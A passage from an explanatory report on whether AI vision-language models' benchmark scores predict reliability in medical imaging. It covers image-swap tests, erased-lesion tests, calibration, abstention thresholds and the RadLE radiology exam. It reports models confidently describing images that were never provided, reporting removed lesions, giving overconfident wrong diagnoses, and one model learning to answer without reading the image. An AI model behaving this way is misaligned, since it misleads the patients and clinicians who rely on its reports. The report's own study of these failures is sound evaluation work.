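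The pattern failed when models had to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that was not in their training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The pattern was also weak when the researchers added a common kind of random noise to small photographs.

Later work suggests that the straight lines partly reflect the choice of test images. Models can rely on features that merely accompany the right answer, such as grass behind cows, and fail when that association changes. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular test sets lack the changes that would expose this. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang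 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the line can hold for such a test set as a whole but not for some groups of related images within it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data are less accurate on new data.

### What each study sampled

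The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things.

| Study | What was compared | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations of language models | 12 benchmarks without images | One component explains 79% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 32 models | General benchmarks and physical-world tests | Rank correlation of 0.95 between summaries |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models | 38 benchmarks | One capability per model explains 81% on well-covered benchmarks |
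| *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* | 16 architectures | ImageNet and 12 web collections | Rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 |
| Ke and colleagues | 16 architectures, trained on X-rays | ImageNet and chest X-rays | Rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.08 |
| Miller and colleagues | Over 3,000 trained classifiers | The same classes in old and new images | Nearly straight lines, but not for tumour tissue |

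The studies of current models support predictions about a new model on familiar benchmarks. Predicting results on a new kind of task is riskier, because twelve or even 38 benchmarks are a small, non-random sample of tasks. Navasardyan and Davtyan, for example, chose tests that developers often report. Developers also try to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks, and they are less likely to do this for a particular hospital's mammograms. None of the six studies compared description scores with the share of dangerous cases that a classifier misses at a fixed threshold.

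### Rank, level and error bound

Even a perfect correlation between scores on two tasks would not show whether a model is reliable. In a hypothetical example, three models describe everyday images and then look for cancer in mammograms from 500 women who have it.

| Model | Description score | Sensitivity | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 150 |
| B | 93% | 75% | 125 |
| C | 96% | 80% | 100 |

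The correlation between description score and sensitivity is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the sensitivities were 97%, 98% and 99%, because a correlation does not change when every score rises by the same amount or the gaps between scores shrink in proportion. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation whether the best model misses 100 cancers or five.

The description scores do predict the models' rank. Someone who could test only one of the three on mammograms should pick C. (Three models would also come out in the same order by luck one time in six, so in practice this would need many more models.)

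Predicting the level of sensitivity requires the equation of the line:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 70 + \tfrac{5}{3} \times (\text{description score} - 90).$$

A fourth model with a description score of 94.5% should then have a sensitivity of 77.5%. But someone had to measure the first three models on mammograms to get the equation. The equation also implies that a model with a perfect description score would have a sensitivity of about 87%. If a screening programme requires 95% sensitivity, no description score is high enough.

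Among current models, too, scores on one task can help predict which model will do better on another without predicting how well it will do. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test on CT and MRI scans, general models had higher average accuracy than models with medical training, which is some evidence that general ability transfers to medical tasks. But the best average was 63.6%. One general model, InternVL3.5-8B, answered 93.3% of multiple-choice questions about anatomy correctly, while models did poorly at telling specific diseases apart. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a test of Korean medical licensing questions with images, a general model scored 83.7% and the best medical model 66.1%. The general model is clearly the better candidate, but its exam score does not show how many tumours it would miss.

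Models' scores are harder to predict than their ranking, even within a single benchmark. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues drew random samples of questions from 18 benchmarks, about half of the questions were usually enough to reproduce the ranking almost exactly. Predicting the scores took over 90% of the questions, though the criterion was somewhat stricter.

A safety-critical use also needs an error bound, a limit that the rate of dangerous errors is very unlikely to exceed. Suppose that a large group of models has sensitivities with a standard deviation $s$ of 5 points, and that their correlation with description scores is $r = 0.95$. The typical error of a prediction is

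$$s\sqrt{1 - r^2} = 5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

If the line predicts a sensitivity of 99% for a new model, the true value could plausibly be 96%. The model would then miss about 20 of the 500 cancers instead of five. A 3-point error hardly matters for deciding which models to look at, but here it quadruples the number of missed cancers. The prediction is also an average over all the cancers in the test, so even if it is accurate, the model could miss every tumour of a rare type.

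### Choosing which models to test

The third premise is therefore partly right. Models that do well on one visual task usually do better than average on others, and description scores can help a developer decide which models to test further. The scores are most useful for excluding weak models, such as the captioning systems of 2017, and less useful for choosing between two recent models whose scores differ by a point, so a shortlist should include several models with similar scores. Even benchmarks meant to measure closely related things can rank middling models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found this for five tests of whether language models give harmful answers.

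Before using description scores for more than a shortlist, a developer would have to measure sensitivity and specificity on the safety-critical task for many models of about the same age and quality as the new one. The developer would then have to predict the results of other models, not used to fit the line, with errors much smaller than the error rate the use can tolerate. This would have to hold for each important type of case and at the threshold planned for use. The predictions could then serve as a starting estimate, to be corrected by a smaller direct test. But by then the developer would already have the mammograms needed to test the new model directly.

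## Whether correct answers depend on the image

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that a model's correct answers depend on the image. But a program can answer correctly without receiving the X-ray, for example by always answering "yes" in a test where most patients have the finding.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test data without being the evidence for it. It may be in the question, because a model can answer from how common the named finding is. It may also be in the image. If the hospital that treats the sickest patients prints its own mark on its X-rays, the mark predicts disease.

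Older image classifiers often took shortcuts of this kind. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) lists several that relied on skin markings or the hospital an image came from instead of signs of disease. It cites DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who showed that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could look accurate because of such shortcuts and then fail at new hospitals.

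Vision-language models can also take shortcuts by relying on the text instead of the image. Balanced accuracy reveals the simplest of these shortcuts, because a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%.

But most tests mix several questions. Suppose a test asks about an enlarged heart in 100 X-rays, 90 of which show one, and about a collapsed lung in another 100, 10 of which show one. A program that answers "yes" to every heart question and "no" to every lung question gets 90 of the 100 positive cases and 90 of the 100 negative cases right. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, even though it has not used the X-rays. An evaluator can detect this by keeping the question the same and changing the image.

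### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Five were vision-language models, two of them with medical training. Two were language models that received the question without the X-ray. The eighth, RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray, which it converted into numbers for a simple classifier trained on each finding.

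All 2,548 questions had "yes" or "no" as the correct answer. In 452, the finding was present and a radiologist had marked its location. Another 1,400 came from a mixture of X-rays with and without the finding. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

For the main test, the researchers replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, the new X-ray agrees with the old one about the finding in question: both show it or neither does. In an opposite-label swap, one shows it and the other doesn't. Two rates summarize what happens to the answers a system originally got right:

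- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.

A perfect reader of X-rays would score 100% on both. A system that ignores the image would have a UAR of 100% and an OFR of 0%. A system could also have a high OFR simply because its answers change whenever the X-ray does, whatever the X-ray shows. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract the share of answers that change after a same-label swap, and call the result the swap specificity premium:

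$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}).$$

For Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, the premium is 48.4 − (100 − 74.3), or 22.7. The table lists the premiums for all eight systems. Some differ slightly from the formula's result because the number of usable cases varied between swaps.

| System | Receives | Correct answers, all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
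| RAD-DINO | X-ray | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

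The top four systems used the image. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered "yes" regardless of what they showed. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes barely depended on the finding. Each system behaved as it had before when the researchers repeated the swaps with 1,380 questions from CheXpert, another collection of X-rays.

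The four systems that used the image still kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. A system can keep its old answer because it misclassifies the new X-ray, so these figures don't show that about half of the correct answers came from the question. RAD-DINO kept 40% even though it never received a question.

The premium measures accuracy. Each question has one replacement X-ray with the finding and one without, so the average of UAR and OFR is the system's balanced accuracy on the replacements. For Qwen3-VL-32B, that is about 61%. A premium near zero shows that the answers do not depend on whether the finding is present. A low positive premium, like Qwen's, may mean that the system relies on the question or that it reads X-rays poorly, and the swaps cannot distinguish between the two.

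### Hiding the finding or the whole X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues also put a black rectangle over the region that the radiologist had marked. Gemma-4-26B then changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 9.6% when the rectangle covered a similar region elsewhere. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%. Both models therefore kept most of their correct answers when the region that was supposed to justify them was hidden.

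This result is less damning than it sounds, because two radiologists who took the same test on 100 of the X-rays, judging from whatever remained visible, also kept most of their correct answers. One changed 38.4% of them and the other 13.3%, while the three vision-language models that used the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. A finding often extends beyond the hidden rectangle. The rectangles were also imprecise: when two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, one rated 58 as accurate and the other 47.

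Removing the X-ray altogether is simpler but harder to interpret. When the researchers showed a photograph of a cat instead, the same three models answered "no" whenever they answered at all. (Gemma usually refused: "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest.") Their correct "no" answers therefore stayed the same except where they refused, and they lost every correct "yes". A model can thus use the X-ray and still give the same answer without it, because its default answer happens to be right.

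### High scores without an X-ray

On the 452 questions in which the finding was present, the language model MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% without any X-rays, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which was given them. MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to nearly every question, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on these 452. On the 1,400 mixed questions it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering "no" would have scored.

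On the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 63.4% for Gemma and 53.0% for the language model, so the X-rays helped Gemma by about ten points. They would have seemed to make Gemma worse if judged by plain accuracy on the 452 questions.

Comparisons with radiologists can mislead in the same way. Three radiologists read 80 difficult X-rays, all showing the finding, and scored between 59% and 81%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. On 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. A claim that a model outperforms doctors therefore means little unless the test includes enough patients without the condition.

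### Descriptions of images that do not exist

The systems in this audit were open models, most of them fairly small. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models of late 2025 by asking about images that were not attached. Its 200 questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to street scenes. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that benchmarks often include, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

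The researchers call such a description a mirage. Unlike a caption that adds a nonexistent bench to a real picture, a mirage describes an image that was never provided. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal, and melanoma and heart attacks were among the common diagnoses. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore have received a cancer diagnosis instead of an error message.

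Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with the images left out and divided each score by the score with images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly without the images, or 43.8%. With them it scored 61.5%, so it kept

$$\frac{43.8}{61.5} \approx 71\%$$

of its score. The models kept 70% to 80% on average, and medical benchmarks tended to be at the high end.

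These ratios overstate how much the models can work out from the text, because random guessing also earns points. If every MicroVQA question had five options, guessing would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 would then score 23.8 points above guessing, compared with 41.5 points above it with them, and the ratio would fall to 57%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random without them.

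Guessing cannot explain another of their results, however. They trained a small language model with no visual encoder on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options. A model can therefore score high on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray, though this does not show that the other models exploited the same patterns.

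One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly this way, which left 23% to 26% of each of three benchmarks. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That drop is not a fair estimate of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images. With five options or fewer, guessing would score at least 20%, so 15.4% is worse than guessing. The deletion removes questions whose text suggests the right answer, as well as questions that a model got right by luck, but keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend the reduced benchmarks only for comparing the models that took part in the deletion, and they do not claim that models never use images.

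### Current models and erased lesions

The models in *Mirage* are about a year old, and their developers have replaced them. Several earlier experiments also used outdated models. Gurram and colleagues cite one in which most models answered medical questions well above chance without the image, even though the experimenters had chosen questions that need it. In another, a model's accuracy fell steeply when a misleading case history accompanied the image.

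Newer models appear to handle missing images better. Gurram and colleagues tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced 183 medical images with plain grey ones and asked whether there was a polyp, a tumour or another abnormality. No model reported a finding on any grey image, and all asked for a better image. However, the instructions explicitly gave asking for a better image as an option, and a grey image is easier to notice than a missing one, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

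They also tried a subtler change. They erased the lesion from 219 images with a program that fills a region in to match its surroundings. Since a model might react to the traces of editing, they made a control version of each image in which the program filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then compared how often a model denied the finding, which includes referring the case to someone else:

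$$\text{evidence gap} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

A model has a gap of 0 if it always gives the same answer or if it denies the finding whenever it detects editing. Gemini 4 Argon denied the finding in 58.9% of the erased images and about 12% of the controls, a gap of 47 points. This was the largest gap among the nine models, and the smallest was 27 points. The table shows three of these models and MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on edited images of the same kind.

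| Model | Correct when the lesion is there | Reports the erased lesion | Reports a finding in unedited healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

An ordinary sensitivity test would show the commercial models scoring within three points of one another, but their scores differ by up to 18 points when the lesions are erased from the images. Asking the models to be careful or to reason for longer did not solve the problem.

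Some of these reports may have been correct, because erasing a lesion can leave traces of the disease. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The nine commercial models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 images that the specialists judged free of it. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 56%, but even 32% is high for a lesion that a specialist could not see. Surrounding tissue or a surgical instrument in the picture might have prompted the answers.

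Gurram and colleagues also used pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without. Gemini 4 Argon answered that there was no polyp in 79% of the frames without one and in 32% of the frames with one. The model was clearly using the image, and the 47-point gap between these rates was the same as on the edited images.

MedScope-4B did much worse on these frames than on erased lesions. Its gap fell from 76 points to 24, the same as that of the model it was built from. It also answered "absent" for all 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs from new patients, having had almost no examples of that condition in training. So, as with other evaluations, a developer can train a model to do well on a test of image use without much improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

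### Everyday images and medical images

The transfer argument starts from everyday images, so it matters whether a model that relies on those images also relies on medical ones. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, by replacing the images in general and medical benchmarks with very similar ones. Accuracy fell by 48 to 61 points on the general benchmarks, but by at most 6.5 points on the medical ones.

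Part of this difference is to be expected. Chest X-rays resemble each other more than holiday photographs do, so a similar X-ray may support the same answer. The models also had less accuracy to lose on the medical questions. In a separate comparison on 400 of these questions, one Qwen model was right 56.5% of the time with the real image and 43.5% with a blank one. But these two factors can't easily explain all of a gap of more than 40 points, which suggests that a model's reliance on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its reliance on scans.

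Medical training does not necessarily help. Another group had trained the same model further on about 23,000 questions with medical images, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy with the image rose by about two points, to 58.8%, while its accuracy without the image rose by 20 points, to 54.8%. The model seems to have mostly learned which answers were likely, which earned the same reward as reading the image.

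### Consistency as a misleading sign

Evaluators sometimes test reliability by rewording a question and checking whether the answer stays the same. Rewording is a problem for these models, as McLaughlin and colleagues found with pneumonia, but a model can also pass this test by ignoring the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested five versions of two medical models on chest X-rays. They reworded each question five times and also asked it without the X-ray. They called an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same across every wording and without the X-ray.

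LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, was the most consistent. On 732 questions from the PadChest collection, rewording the question changed its answer only 1.5% of the time. It was right 82.6% of the time, slightly more than the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes". 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous".

Training for consistency worsened the problem in the other model, MedGemma. The table shows results for 98 questions from another collection, in which about half of the correct answers were "yes".

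| Version of MedGemma | Answer changes with wording | "Dangerous" answers | All answers unchanged without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| Some layers trained for consistency | 20.4% | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| All layers trained for consistency | 4.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |

The share of "dangerous" answers tripled, but partly because of how the term is defined. Only a consistent answer can count as "dangerous", so a model that becomes more consistent will give more "dangerous" answers even if it uses the X-ray as much as before. The last column avoids this problem by adding the inconsistent answers, and it still rises from 55% to 81%. These figures come from only 98 questions, but the same column rises from 43% to 79% on the 861 PadChest questions.

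"Dangerous" is also too strong for some of these answers. If a model would guess "no" without an X-ray and correctly answers "no" after examining a healthy chest, its answer counts as dangerous under this definition. Some agreement between the two answers is unavoidable on a yes-or-no question, so the test tells us more about a whole set of answers than about any single one. If 98.5% of answers stay the same across both sick and healthy patients, the X-rays must have had little influence on them.

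### Tests that an outsider can run

An evaluator can run all of these tests by sending inputs to a model and reading its answers. Gurram and colleagues tested the commercial models through their providers' ordinary interfaces. Methods that inspect a model's attention or internal activity need deeper access. An attention map shows where a model attends, but not whether changing that region would change its answer.

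The tests vary in how much preparation they take.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the image out | The original questions | The default answer may happen to be right |
| Swap the image | A second image with a known label | The two patients differ in other ways too |
| Hide the finding | An expert's mark on each image | The finding may be visible elsewhere, and the black patch is unusual |
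| Erase the finding | An expert's mark, editing software and specialists to check the result | Traces of the finding or of the editing may remain |

Running the test once more without the images takes little effort and shows how many points are available from the text alone, so there is little reason to skip it. Swapping each image for another takes slightly more work and gives the clearest evidence, provided that the evaluator uses both same-label and different-label swaps. Without same-label swaps, a model whose answers change at random would appear to be using the image.

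Passing a swap test shows that a model's answers depend on something in the image that tends to accompany the finding, but not necessarily on the finding itself. For instance, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube to treat it, and a model that had learned to detect the tube would pass. It would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testers could expose this by erasing the visible signs of the collapse and leaving the tube in place, if they thought of it beforehand.

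Passing the test also doesn't show that a model is accurate enough to use. Qwen3-VL-32B passed even though its balanced accuracy on the replacement X-rays was only about 61%. Failing is stronger evidence that a model isn't useful. LLaVA-Med's answers contained no information about the patients, so no threshold or change in prevalence could make them useful.

### Image use in descriptions and in diagnoses

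The fourth premise is fairly safe for the description tests that the transfer argument starts with. The instruction to describe an image gives no clue about what the image shows, so a model that described 200 varied scenes as well as the best human describers must have drawn most of its content from the images, even if a few words came from the preceding text. This holds even though Murlidaran and Eckstein found that models and people often relied on different parts of the picture.

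A question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" differs because it names the finding and leaves two possible answers, one of which may be right most of the time. Evidence from late 2026 indicates that leading models do use medical images to answer such questions, but also often report a lesion that has been removed from the image. Models that detect real lesions equally well differ in how often they make this error. A hospital would therefore have to test for it with its own questions and images, including many in which the finding is absent.

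## Confidence, and when a model should refer a case to a person

A model that reports a polyp where there is none does less harm if it also marks the case as doubtful, because a doctor can then check it. Abstention means declining to answer, usually so that a person decides. Abstaining could make even a fairly inaccurate model safe to use, if the model abstains on the cases it would get wrong. This requires a measure of confidence that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and a rule for how much confidence is enough for the model to answer.

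### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of four open models on 1,552 multiple-choice questions from the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialty training. It measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the option it chose.

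| Model | Mean confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 75.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 62.1% |

All four models were badly overconfident. At almost every confidence level below 90%, fewer than half of their answers were right. These models are small, and larger ones answer far more questions correctly. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026), the best model answered 94.8% of the questions correctly on four Spanish specialty exams from January 2026.

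To show which cases to refer, a model's confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. A model that was right 76% of the time and reported 76% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this separation discrimination and measures it with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On the Spanish exam it was about 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 would mean that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

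A model's calibration can improve without its discrimination improving. MedGemma's average confidence was about five points lower than Gemma's, which brought it slightly closer to MedGemma's accuracy. But MedGemma's discrimination was the same as Gemma's, and it was 2.3 points less accurate. A hospital might mistake the lower confidence for better judgement, when the medical training had only lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

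### Answering fewer cases

A developer can reduce a model's error rate by having it answer only the cases it is most confident about. Gemma got 24.2 of every 100 exam questions wrong, including about 6.1 of the ten it was least confident about. If it had referred those ten to a person, it would have made 18.1 errors in the remaining 90, and its error rate would have fallen from 24% to 20%.

That is a modest gain for referring a tenth of the questions. Three-quarters of Gemma's errors were among the answers it was more confident in, and removing them would mean referring many more questions, most of which it would have answered correctly. The error rate among answered cases therefore means little unless the developer also reports the share of cases answered, since a model that answers one easy case in a hundred and refers the rest may make no errors.

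### When an answer is worth the risk

How many cases to refer depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and a referral scores 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p - k(1-p)$$

on average. This is greater than zero when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer ($k$) | Answer when the chance of being right exceeds |
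|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The reasoning is the same as for the flagging threshold in cancer screening, except that $p$ is now the chance that the answer is right rather than the chance that the woman has cancer. One kind of wrong answer can also do more harm than the other. If $k$ is 1 for a wrong "cancer" and 99 for a wrong "no cancer", the model should flag a woman when her probability of cancer is above 50%, clear her when it is below 1%, and refer her to a radiologist when it is in between.

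The rule treats a referral as neutral, which is a simplification. A referral takes someone's time, and that person may also be wrong. If the person is right with probability $h$ and their time costs $r$ points, a referral is worth $h - k(1-h) - r$, and the model should answer when

$$p > h - \frac{r}{1+k}.$$

The threshold is 75% instead of 90% when $k = 9$, the doctor is right in 80% of such cases, and the penalty for using the doctor's time is half a point. Without the time penalty, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the doctor. Here $h$ is the doctor's accuracy on the referred cases, which will often be lower than usual because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too.

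### Tests that reward guessing

A test that scores only accuracy sets $k$ to 0, so the threshold is 0% and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best policy under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 four-option questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 7.5 of them right on average and scores 77.5. It ranks higher even though it gives 22.5 wrong answers and the first model gives none. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, the second model would score −125.

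Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that models keep inventing answers because developers train them to do well on such tests. This explanation is plausible, but their proof shows only that guessing raises scores on these tests, not that the tests cause models to guess in ordinary use. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of their team, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

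Their remedy is to state the threshold in the instructions, telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The model can then adjust to each threshold. Without a stated threshold, the ranking depends on a penalty that the models could not take into account, since higher penalties favor more cautious models.

However, a penalty for wrong answers matters only if it is large enough to make abstaining worthwhile. The Spanish exam gives three points for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one, so $k$ is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. The four models were right 30% to 45% of the time even on the tenth of questions where they were least confident. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested a policy of abstaining below the threshold, and it never left a question blank. The exam therefore could not test whether a model can identify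 its weak answers.

On the 2023 questions, Gemma would have ranked about 1,628th in the country and could have chosen among 43 of 45 specialties. If each wrong answer had lost nine times as many points as a right answer gained, Gemma would have scored about −142 points per 100 questions across all the exams by answering everything, much worse than if it had referred every question to a person.

### Radiology's Last Exam

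Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version, from September 2025, consisted of 50 CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays that radiologists struggle with. It scored only accuracy. Radiologists got 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

That November, the laboratory gave the same cases to Google's new Gemini 3 Pro. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that it scored 51%, three cases more than the trainees, and was the first general model to do better than them. In three further runs with more reasoning, it scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, a range of four cases, which is larger than its lead over the trainees. Its improvement on GPT-5, by more than ten cases, is much harder to attribute to chance.

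One of the cases was acute appendicitis. GPT-5's written reasoning switched between two forms of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into another part, then turned to Crohn's disease, and ended with a wrong diagnosis of intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro located the inflamed appendix and ruled out the alternatives. The shifts in GPT-5's reasoning were a useful warning, but accuracy scores don't reflect them.

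RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, scores models on both their diagnoses and their confidence across 200 cases. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores 0. A confident answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists.

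Gemini 3 Pro was still the best model on accuracy alone, and it came close to the radiologists. On the confidence-weighted score, the radiologists got 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Each of the 200 cases was worth up to 10 points, so the gap is equivalent to about 23 fully confident misdiagnoses that should have been "I don't know". Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open models and those with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with considerable confidence. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that model confidence is linked to how well radiologists and language models work together, so confident errors can mislead the person who reads the answer.

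A third ranking measured how well models handed over doubtful cases, combining the reliability of their answers, the share of cases they answered and their success in referring the rest. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first. Meta had recently cut that model's rate of invented answers almost in half by getting it to decline to answer more often. Grok 4.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor but invented more answers. So developers can improve abstention, but it does not automatically improve as models gain knowledge.

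The scoring has two weaknesses as a guide to clinical use. A wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is a low threshold for a diagnosis. If the reward and penalty also match at the lower confidence levels, a model can raise its expected score by overstating its confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points at full confidence but only 1 point at a level worth half as much. The Brier score does not reward overstatement. For the same case, the expected squared error is 0.40 if the model reports 100% confidence and 0.24 if it reports 60%, which is the lowest value possible.

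The experts' score of 988.7 is less than half of the maximum, so these cases are hard even for experts. Newer models have come out since July, including Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models Gurram and colleagues tested on erased lesions. The laboratory plans to keep adding models to the test.

### Asking the same question again

Gemini's three runs on the first RadLE had similar totals, but similar totals don't show whether it failed on the same cases each time. Accuracy cannot distinguish between fixed failures and random ones, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. They propose a measure of outcome consistency,

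$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of cases and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of repeated runs in which the model gets case $t$ right. A case contributes 1 if the model is always right or always wrong about it, and 0 if it is right half the time.

Two hypothetical models each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. In every run, the first is right about the same 80 cases in 100 and wrong about the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of being right about each case, independently in each run.

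| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one run | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer in three runs | 80% | 90% |
| Cases in which three runs agree | 100% | 52% |
| Accuracy when three runs agree | 80% | 98% |

If failures are random, a hospital could run the model three times on each case and refer every case where the answers differ. It would refer 48% of cases and get an error rate below 2% on the rest. If failures are fixed, running the model again doesn't help to find them. If the 20 cases have something in common, such as a rare type of tumour, every patient with that tumour gets a wrong answer. But someone who discovers the pattern can send all such patients to a doctor from the start.

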